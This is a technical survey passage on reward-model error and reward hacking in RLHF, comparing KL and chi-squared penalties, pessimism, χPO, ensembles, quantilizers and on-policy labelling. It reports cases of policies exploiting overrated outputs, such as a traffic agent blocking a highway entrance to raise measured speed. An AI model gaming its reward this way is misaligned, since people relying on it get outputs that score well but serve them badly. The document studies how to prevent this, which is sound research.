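In the earlier example, a set $S$ had probability 0.001 under the reference policy, a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The learned reward was correct for all other outputs, so the reward model's mean squared error is 0.001. A policy that produces only outputs in $S$, in their original proportions, makes each of them 1,000 times as probable. Its coverage coefficient is therefore $0.001 \times 1{,}000^2 = 1{,}000$, and the bound is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.001} = 1$. The actual error is also 1, so no tighter bound is possible without more information about where the errors are.

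Comparisons determine only reward differences, so the size of the error $e$ depends on a free constant for each prompt. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by applying the bound to the difference in reward between an output of $\pi$ and an output of the reference policy. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtract from each reward the average reward of the reference policy's outputs for that prompt, then bound regret using the squared error that remains.

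If realizability holds, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and the bound in proportion to $\sqrt{C(\pi)/n}$. A policy with a coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ of 1,000 therefore needs 1,000 times as many comparisons as the reference policy for the same guarantee.

The coefficient can become extremely large for long texts, because probability ratios multiply from token to token. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this growth the curse of horizon. With a coverage coefficient of $e^{25}$, as in the run by Bai and colleagues, the bound would guarantee an average error below 0.1 only if the mean squared error were below about $10^{-13}$.

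Jiang and Xie explain that reinforcement learning can often escape this curse because many different sequences of actions pass through the same state. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so different sequences never lead to the same state. When RLHF works in practice, it must be because the reward model generalizes between similar texts. The bound ignores this generalization and allows for the worst case, in which all of the error falls on the texts the policy produces.

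### Why a KL penalty can fail

The next table shows what happens as a policy moves into $S$ while keeping the proportions inside and outside the set unchanged.

| Share of outputs in $S$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 249 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
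| 100% | 6.9 | 999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving wholly into $S$ gives a KL divergence of only 6.9 but a chi-squared divergence of 999. If $S$ had a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence would double, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to 999,999. Coverage can be poor even when the KL divergence is small. A policy that places 1% of its outputs in a set with probability one in a billion has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a coverage coefficient of about 100,000.

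The two penalties therefore lead to very different policies. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy produced outputs in $S$ 13% of the time, and halving $\beta$ raised this to 96%. Under a penalty of $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, the shares would be 0.35% and 0.6%. The policy's excess probability on $S$ is then proportional to $1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ at most doubles it. With the chi-squared penalty, a developer who chose $\beta$ somewhat too small would lose a little true reward instead of nearly all of it.

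### Pessimism

A penalty on distance treats all rare outputs alike, even those whose reward the developer could predict well from other comparisons. Pessimism instead scores each output by a low estimate of its reward, which is far below the best guess only where the data leave the reward uncertain.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The method starts by fitting the weights $\hat\theta$ to the comparisons in the usual way. It then forms a confidence set, which contains every set of weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well. Each policy gets the lowest expected reward that any weights in this set would give it, and the method picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For a single output with features $\phi$, the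 low estimate is, apart from a small stabilizing term,

$$\hat\theta^{\top}(\phi - v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\phi-v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi-v)}.$$

Here $v$ is the feature vector of a baseline output, which is needed because comparisons measure only differences between outputs. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the compared outputs differed in each direction, and $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The subtracted term is large in directions where the compared outputs hardly differed. In the earlier ten-feature example, the tenth weight had a standard error of 1.3, so an output 5 units from the baseline in that feature would lose about 6.5 points for each standard error the developer chose to subtract.

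The advantage of pessimism shows in a short argument. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected reward, $\hat V(\pi)$ its estimate, and $u(\pi)$ a margin of error such that $|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le u(\pi)$ for every policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy we hope to match. A greedy learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate, so

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\hat\pi) - u(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi^*) - u(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi^*) - u(\pi^*) - u(\hat\pi).$$

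The last term is the margin for whatever policy the learner happened to pick, and a greedy learner tends to pick one whose estimate is badly wrong. The guarantee is useful only if the data cover every policy it might pick. A pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest $\hat V(\pi) - u(\pi)$ instead, so

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\hat\pi) - u(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi^*) - u(\pi^*) \ge V(\pi^*) - 2u(\pi^*).$$

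The margin for the chosen policy no longer appears, so the data need to cover only $\pi^*$. Because the argument holds for any $\pi^*$, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy the data cover. Theorists use "single-policy coverage" for the requirement that the data cover $\pi^*$, and "all-policy coverage" for the stronger requirement that they cover every policy.

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four outputs in which this difference determines the result. The true reward depends on only two features. The first lowers it by 1 and is present in $a_1$ and $a_2$, while the second raises it by 0.1 and is present in $a_1$ and $a_4$. The true rewards of $a_1$ to $a_4$ are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so they provide a precise estimate of the second feature's effect but no information about the first's. The remaining comparison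 is between $a_2$ and $a_3$.

With probability 27%, the rater in that one comparison prefers $a_2$, the worse output. The fitted weight of the first feature is then positive, so the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 point compared with $a_4$. Adding comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ does not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected regret stays above 0.1 for every $n$. The pessimistic learner uses $a_3$ as its baseline. It subtracts a large amount from $a_1$ and $a_2$, because a single comparison links them to $a_3$, and little from $a_4$, which differs from $a_3$ only in the well-measured feature. The pessimistic learner's regret therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

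This success depends on the baseline. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data, which in this example belongs to $a_2$. Relative to $a_2$, the data measure $a_1$ well and the other two outputs badly, so the pessimistic learner would stay with $a_1$ or $a_2$ and lose about 1 point whatever the rater chose. One noisy comparison cannot establish which pair of outputs is better, so the learner favours the pair that contains the baseline. Its guarantee holds with either baseline, but with $a_2$ the best output no longer counts as covered.

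### Chi-squared preference optimization

Nobody can compute the confidence set exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, including the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and regard their analysis as a theoretical reason for such penalties. Huang and colleagues agree that a penalty can implement pessimism but prove that KL divergence is the wrong penalty. The chi-squared divergence is suitable because it is the quantity in the coverage bound, so subtracting it lowers a policy's score more when the bound allows a larger error.

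Their method, χPO, changes one expression in DPO. It is equivalent to subtracting $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, and the implicit reward becomes

$$r(x,a) = \beta\,\big(w + \log w\big) + c(x), \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

DPO has only $\log w$ inside the brackets. χPO keeps the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce an output's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the implicit reward no longer applies. χPO also clips very large reward differences.

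The extra $w$ limits how far any output's probability can rise. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the mixed penalty makes an output at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as probable, whereas under a KL penalty the factor can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is at most about 21 under the mixed penalty and can reach about 485 million under the KL penalty.

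Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a safe output that has reward 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's outputs. Two other outputs have probability $1/(2n)$ each, so $n$ comparisons may well include neither. The learner knows that one of them has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. All remaining outputs have reward 0. If the data contain neither rare output, the learner may guess wrong. In that case, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-penalized policy produces the bad rare output 96% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.48 lower than that of always giving the safe output. The policy with the mixed penalty produces the bad rare output 0.5% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.003 lower.

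The KL penalty would work in this small example with a better choice of $\beta$; at $\beta \approx 0.145$ the loss is only 0.03. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that in some problems no value of $\beta$ works. They also show that a remedy others had proposed, adding ordinary fine-tuning on the reference policy's outputs to DPO, gives the same guarantee only if the set of policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

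For χPO itself, they prove that with high probability its regret relative to any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent and $V$ is a limit on the differences between implicit rewards. This is a guarantee under single-policy coverage. It assumes Bradley–Terry choices and realizability, and the factor $e^{2R}$ is already about 400 for a reward range of 3. The developer must also set $\beta$ according to $C(\pi^*)$, which is unknown. Without this knowledge, the guarantee contains $C(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root.

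The assumption that each output has a single true reward also matters. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough if preferences may be circular. Establishing that a policy is good then requires estimating how it fares against every other policy, including those the data do not cover. In their counterexample, every method has a substantial expected error on at least one of two problems, no matter how many comparisons it gets.

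They tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows each method's win rate against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
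| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more robust to a badly chosen setting. But at the standard setting for DPO, in the first row, the difference is within the noise, and the best results of the two methods are nearly equal. The rows with equal $\beta$ also favour χPO somewhat, because it adds a second penalty to the one DPO already has. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the chi-squared penalty makes overoptimization less likely, but not the claim that it finds better policies than a well-tuned KL penalty.

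### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The coverage bound uses the size of the reward model's error. A developer might instead know the correlation $\rho$ between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's outputs, for example from a set of trusted labels. Laidlaw and colleagues start from this correlation in earlier work. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on that work in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all reward functions that have correlation $\rho$ with the learned reward.

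The worst case has an exact formula. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $m$ be the policy's average learned reward in these units. The true improvement over the reference policy is then at least

$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - m^2}.$$

The chi-squared divergence of any policy is at least $m^2$. If a policy raises probabilities exactly in proportion to the learned reward, its divergence equals $m^2$, the second term vanishes, and the developer can count on a share $\rho$ of the gain. The guarantee is much weaker for a policy that concentrates on a rare set. Suppose the policy moves wholly into a set with probability 0.001 whose learned reward is 3 standard deviations above average, and the correlation is 0.9. The formula then allows a true reward 11 standard deviations below the reference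 policy's. It guarantees an improvement only if the correlation exceeds 0.995.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards in five environments than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which subtracts a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This is expected, since their method optimizes worst-case reward. They also found that average reward was higher, and varied less, over a large range of correlations, which is more informative. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, they can rule out many of the worst cases, and the weights in the remaining worst case indicate which features the policy depends on.

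The guarantee does not cover outputs that the reference policy never produces, because a correlation on the reference policy's outputs does not limit the reward elsewhere. The guarantee also assumes that the correlation is positive, and this assumption fails in the rare-set example. There, the learned and true rewards differ from their usual values only in $S$, where the learned reward is too high and the true reward is low, so their correlation is −1.

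### Ensembles and shared errors

Another way to approximate pessimism is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights, and to lower an output's score when they disagree about it. The developer might use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This relies on the models extrapolating differently where the data don't determine the reward.

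Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The method discounts a reward when disagreement is high either among several networks that estimate future reward or among annotators who rated the same action. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three synthetic annotators that could rate any action, whereas human raters could not rate every text a language model might write.

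Singha assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the two disagreements. This assumption fails when the models in an ensemble share an error. If every reward model overrates $S$ by the same amount, they agree perfectly on $S$, and even the lowest score is 1.

The disagreement among an ensemble's members can understate their shared error. Suppose each member's error on an output has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9. The scores of five members then have a standard deviation of only about 0.32, but their average is typically off by 0.96. Subtracting two standard deviations of disagreement would lower the score by 0.63, less than the typical error. With 100 members the average would still be off by 0.95, because averaging removes only the part of the error that the members do not share. Optimization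 increases the error by favouring outputs that every member overrates.

Reward models built from the same base model and the same comparisons are likely to share errors. For instance, a second network trained on the feeding robot's runs could easily have learned the same misleading feature as the first. An ensemble samples only the functions that training tends to find, which may be a small fraction of those that fit the data.

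An ensemble whose members have different base models should do better. Combining the Qwen and Llama reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues trained would probably have shown disagreement on many of the exploited outputs, but it would still miss any preference that both base models share, such as one for long answers.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimization without estimating uncertainty. It ranks the reference policy's possible outputs by learned reward and samples from the top share $q$ in proportion to their original probabilities. For $q = 0.01$, a developer can approximate this by sampling many outputs from the reference policy and picking one at random from the 1% with the highest learned reward.

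No output becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so any kind of harm becomes at most $1/q$ times as frequent. If the reference policy causes a certain harm once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ causes it at most once in 10,000, however wrong the reward model is. The coverage coefficient is exactly $1/q$, or 100 here. In the rare-set example, the top 1% contains all of $S$, so outputs in $S$ make up 10% of what the quantilizer produces. Best-of-100 sampling gave almost the same share, 9.5%, and is subject to the same kind of limit.

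The guarantee depends on $q$ staying well above the probability of the worst overrated outputs. With $q = 0.1\%$ in the same example, the quantilizer would produce only outputs in $S$.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The coverage bound requires a finite mean squared error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty can do when reward errors are occasionally very large. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

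If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that scores above a million on one output in 100,000 raises its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about $10^{-5}\log(10^{-5}/10^{-18})$, or 0.0003. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

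Such a policy is almost identical to the reference policy, so its true reward is nearly the same, as long as the true reward is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist's rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The term means that a huge learned reward can come with no real improvement, not that the policy has become worse than the reference policy.

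The chi-squared divergence is more robust here too. In the example with $t^{-3}$ it would be 100 million, so even a very small penalty on it would rule that policy out. More generally, the learned reward can rise by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This limit disappears only if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

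Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Light tails are not enough without independence. In the rare-set example, errors never exceed 1, so they are light-tailed, but they occur only on bad outputs, and a weak KL penalty fails completely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice.

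They find the same contrast when they select all outputs above some threshold of learned reward, as a quantilizer does. With sufficiently heavy-tailed independent errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward of the selected outputs back to its level before selection, because nearly all of them passed the threshold through error. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, the average true reward keeps rising.

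Reward models do not seem to have this problem at present. Kwa and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A sample of this size is too small to reveal outputs with a probability of one in a million, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The evidence comes from two fairly small reward models, and it concerns the tails of the scores, not of the errors. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, though this does not remove errors below the cap.

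### A reference policy learned from finite data

All these methods rely on the assumption that it is safe to stay close to the reference policy. But the reference policy is also a model trained on a finite amount of text, so its probabilities for unusual outputs are extrapolations too.

Suppose that in an unfamiliar situation the reference policy in effect assigns a 1% chance that people always respond in some strange way. It then produces the strange response at least 1% of the time, even if no person ever would. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most 4.6 and a coverage coefficient of at most 100. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference policy while behaving differently from people. The difference between the reference policy and people should be largest in situations that the training text did not cover.

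This objection weakens the claim that a policy close to the reference policy must be acceptable, because being nearly as good as the reference policy is a useful guarantee only where the reference policy is good. The coverage bound for reward errors is unaffected. If the reference policy wrote the compared outputs, its probabilities are the actual sampling probabilities, however strange they are, and raters had a real chance of seeing the strange response. If a stronger model wrote the outputs, the developer has to measure the probability ratio relative to that model for the bound to apply.

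### What the guarantee leaves out

Staying near the data means giving up good outputs as well as bad ones. A chi-squared penalty would have kept the policy away from the outputs in $S$ even if people would have loved them. Pessimism can recover some of these outputs when the data cover their features, but not when the comparisons leave their reward uncertain. A better method cannot avoid this loss entirely. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards and a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic one's worst-case regret by more than a constant factor.

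Even with a perfect reward model, the coverage coefficient rises steeply as the policy gains more reward. If true rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of outputs gains 2.7 standard deviations with a coverage coefficient of 100. To gain twice as much, it would have to draw from about the top one in eight million, which raises the coefficient to about eight million. At that point, the coverage bound allows a large error unless the reward model is almost perfect on the reference policy's outputs. A developer who wants such outputs and wants to know that they are good needs comparisons that include them.

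## Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

The set of comparisons is finite at any given moment, but a developer can keep adding to it. This is the strongest reason to think reward-model errors are tractable. Optimization moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, so the developer can sample the policy to find where new labels would help most. Once raters have compared those outputs, the next reward model can learn to score the bad ones lower.

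In on-policy labelling, the developer optimizes the policy against the current reward model, samples pairs of outputs from the new policy, has raters compare them, and refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The next round of optimization uses the refitted model. The developer keeps the old comparisons because a model fitted only to the latest ones could become worse at scoring other outputs.

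Ye and colleagues doubt that any fixed dataset could be enough for a language model. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one with seven billion parameters and the other with two billion. A developer who trained the smaller model on comparisons of the larger one's outputs would therefore have very poor coverage even before optimization began.

### Finding the rare set

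In the earlier example, the overrated outputs in $S$ make up one in 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs, so a developer who samples from that policy needs about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one from $S$. If optimization has raised the share of $S$ to one half, five outputs from the optimized policy are enough.

A single comparison that includes an output in $S$ would not correct the reward model, because raters choose the better output only 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5. The developer needs about 43 mixed pairs, each with one output in $S$ and one outside it, for the majority choice to be right with 95% probability. Only one in 500 random pairs from the reference policy is mixed, so the developer would need about 21,500 comparisons. Half of the pairs from the optimized policy are mixed, so about 86 comparisons are enough.

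With a KL penalty of $\beta \approx 0.072$ and the wrong score, the best policy produces outputs in $S$ half the time. If new labels lower the score to its true value, the best policy under the same penalty produces them about once in a million outputs.

However, the developer discovers the error only after the policy has started to exploit it. Until the error is corrected, half of the policy's outputs have a true reward of 0, which lowers the average true reward by 0.25.

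The reward model may also overrate many sets of responses. Suppose there are 100, each overrated for a different reason and by a slightly different amount. Sufficiently strong optimization moves the policy to the highest-scoring set. After new labels correct that error, the next round moves the policy to another set, and this could continue for 100 rounds. If all 100 errors came from one misleading feature, such as length, a single round might correct them all.

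### Cumulative regret

Theorists judge such a loop by its cumulative regret, which adds up the true reward lost in each round. If $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)\big].$$

In the example with 100 sets, the policy loses 0.25 in each of the first 100 rounds and nothing afterward, so its total loss never exceeds 25. Over 10,000 rounds the average loss is only 0.0025, even though half of the policy's outputs in the first 100 rounds are bad.

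A policy's total regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, without any particular round being safe. Many regret bounds grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$. Suppose the bound is exactly $\sqrt T$ and a policy can lose at most 1 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the total loss is then at most 100, or 0.01 per round on average. The policy might lose 0.01 in every round, or it might lose 1 in each of 100 rounds and nothing in the others. Over a million rounds, the bound allows 1,000 complete failures, even though the average loss is at most 0.001.

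The reward model improves faster over repeated rounds of labelling when the labels from one round are more informative about the outputs of later rounds. Ye and colleagues measure this with the eluder coefficient. A round adds to the coefficient if two preference functions could give nearly the same predictions on all the earlier data but different predictions for the new policies. The coefficient limits how often a function that fits the earlier labels can be badly wrong about new outputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is about 10 for a reward with ten unknown weights, but about 10,000 if each of 10,000 responses has its own unrelated score. On-policy labelling therefore still relies on the reward having some structure.

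Ye and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds is at least twice the eluder coefficient and each round has enough comparisons, then with high probability at least one of the resulting policies is nearly optimal. They allow circular preferences, so an optimal policy is one that no other policy would beat, after accounting for the KL penalty. The theorem guarantees only that some round produces a nearly optimal policy, so the developer has to find it with a validation set. With a coefficient of 10, a million candidate preference functions, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real problems may need far fewer comparisons.

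### Which outputs to label

Sampling from the current policy reveals outputs that the reward model overrates, but seldom those it underrates. If the policy never produces an underrated output, comparisons among its samples cannot show that the output is better.

In each round of Ye and colleagues' theoretical method, raters compare outputs from two policies. The first is the best policy according to the current estimates. The second is the policy whose comparison with the first is most uncertain given the data. Nobody can calculate this uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so in their experiments Ye and colleagues instead took the best of four outputs from the current policy. This finds better outputs but stays fairly close to what the policy already does.

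Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also waste labels. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that train several reward models and ask for labels where the models disagree most. In a simple navigation task, these methods often selected behaviour that the current policy would rarely produce. Labelling it might improve the reward model overall, but it did little to help the policy's next update.

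Hu and colleagues instead selected comparisons at random from the policy's most recent runs, usually the last ten. They tested this on six simulated movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks. A program labelled the behaviour according to the true reward. Combined with two other changes to training, the method clearly beat two established methods on all six movement tasks with the same number of labels. Taking 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the policy's whole history made performance worse.

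In one task, making a four-legged robot run, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher than one trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may guide the current policy better because it reflects longer-term consequences. A reward model can therefore be useful without being accurate everywhere, as long as labels keep it accurate on the current policy's behaviour. These tasks give credit for gradual improvement, so exploration could still matter in others. If the best behaviour is very different from the current policy's, recent runs might never include it.

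A learner can also use fewer labels by requesting a comparison only when it is unsure which action is best. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a method that keeps every preference function still compatible with the labels. For each new prompt, the learner lists the actions that at least one of these functions ranks as best. If it lists only one, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise it asks an expert to compare two of the listed actions.

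Let $d$ be the eluder dimension, a close relative of the coefficient above, and $\Delta$ the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other on any prompt. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the number of actions, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\{\sqrt T,\ d/\Delta\}, \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim \min\{T,\ d^2/\Delta^2\}.$$

With $d = 10$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and a million prompts, the regret is about 100 instead of 1,000, and the learner needs labels for about 10,000 prompts, or 1% of them. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound allows a query on every prompt, so it no longer guarantees any saving. Language models are closer to this second case, because the best answer to a prompt usually has many alternatives that are almost as good. The number of actions is also a problem when each possible text is an action.

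The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts, but it requires realizability, meaning that the learner's function class contains the true function. If it doesn't, all the remaining functions may agree on the wrong action, and the learner then stops requesting comparisons. An ensemble of reward models that share an error has the same weakness.

### Online training with and without new labels

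Ye and colleagues tested three rounds of on-policy labelling on a seven-billion-parameter language model. A separate preference model based on Llama 3 provided the labels in place of human raters. In each round, they retrained their own preference model on all the labels collected so far and trained a new policy from the original starting point.

The final online policy won 78% of comparisons against the best policy trained on a fixed dataset, with the labelling model as judge. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses different prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against GPT-4 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-data policy and 4.6% for the starting model. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence because the judge had not supplied the training labels. But the online method also seems to have used more labels, since the labelling model ranked four outputs per prompt instead of two, so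 the experiment does not isolate the benefit of labelling the policy's new outputs.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to ICLR 2026, gives a theoretical argument that seems to imply online training should have no advantage over offline training. It compares offline methods such as DPO, which fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with online methods that first fit a reward model and then train the policy on new outputs scored by it. Suppose reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and training always finds the exact optimum. Then the best-fitting reward model is also the implicit reward of the best-fitting policy, so optimizing against it recovers that policy. With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the model can represent the best possible policy. Under these assumptions, both methods have the same optima, however poor the coverage.

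This argument does not cover collecting new human comparisons. "Online" here means that the policy produces new outputs and a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them. Sampling more outputs this way cannot add information about what people prefer, but asking people to compare those outputs can. So the theorem is not an argument against on-policy labelling.

Its assumptions also fail in practice, as the same work shows. In the experiments, models learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared their summaries with human-written ones. For online training, a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons ranked 25 new summaries for each post, and the policy learned from the best and worst. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

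| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 2.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so more training does not explain the gap. The explanation that held up best in testing is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a good reward model takes less data to learn than a good policy. For two-word summaries, which should be about as hard to judge as to write, the gap nearly disappeared (23.2% against 21.9%). It also disappeared when the reward counted words matching a hidden reference summary, a score that is very hard to estimate without knowing that summary.

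Some of the improvement that Ye and colleagues found could therefore come from online training itself rather than from new labels. A fairer test of on-policy labelling would compare two online methods that use the same total number of human comparisons, where one collects them all at the start and the other collects some during training.

### Repairing a reward function

A developer may already have a reward function that is mostly right. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction that they add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect comparisons between its runs and those of a reference policy, and refit the correction.

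The comparisons alone don't determine how to correct a wrong ranking. If the reward ranks a bad run above a good one, the correction could lower the bad run's score or raise the good one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering the bad run's score, because reward hacking usually involves a reward that is too high. Another penalty discourages changes to the scores of runs that the original reward ranked correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case these assumptions are wrong.

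They tested the method in four simulated environments known for reward hacking. In one, the agent controls self-driving cars, and the original reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The policy optimized for this reward blocks a highway entrance, which keeps traffic already on the highway moving fast. In the others, the agent sets pandemic restrictions, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or waters tomatoes. The preference labels came from the true reward with Bradley–Terry noise.

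After two updates, reward repair performed much better than every alternative in three of the four environments and matched the best alternative in the fourth, the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The final policies from reward repair beat the reference policy in all four environments. Each result is an average over only three runs. With longer training on the repaired rewards, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The repair had corrected the errors that optimization reached during the loop, and longer optimization apparently led to others.

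Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the regret of one version grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the total reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features. That version sometimes has to compare the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, which is infeasible in the larger environments. The version they tested always compares the current policy with the reference policy, so the bound does not apply to it.

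For the simpler version, they prove the weaker result that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If the reference policy were better, the reward refitted to the latest comparisons would have scored it higher than the current policy, and the policy would have changed. The proof assumes error-free labels on every pair of possible runs, which the experiments did not have, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing.

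### Biased labels on a rare subset

The loop corrects errors only if the new labels are right on average. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives a lower bound for a problem where labels are biased on a rare subset of prompts. A share $\alpha$ of prompts is hard. There are two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only on the hard prompts. Labels on those prompts depart from an even split by $\varepsilon$, and labels on all other prompts are coin tosses. Whatever a learner does with $n$ queries, its expected regret in at least one of the worlds is at least

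$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon),$$

where $\gamma$ is the reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong world.

This bound shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 11% of $\gamma$ after 10,000 queries and less than 0.01% after 100,000. The bound therefore doesn't justify the work's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". Gaikwad also shows that knowing which prompts are hard would help a great deal. A learner with this knowledge could reduce its expected regret to a tenth of $\gamma$ with about 115 labels, although it would have to look through about 115,000 prompts to find enough hard ones.

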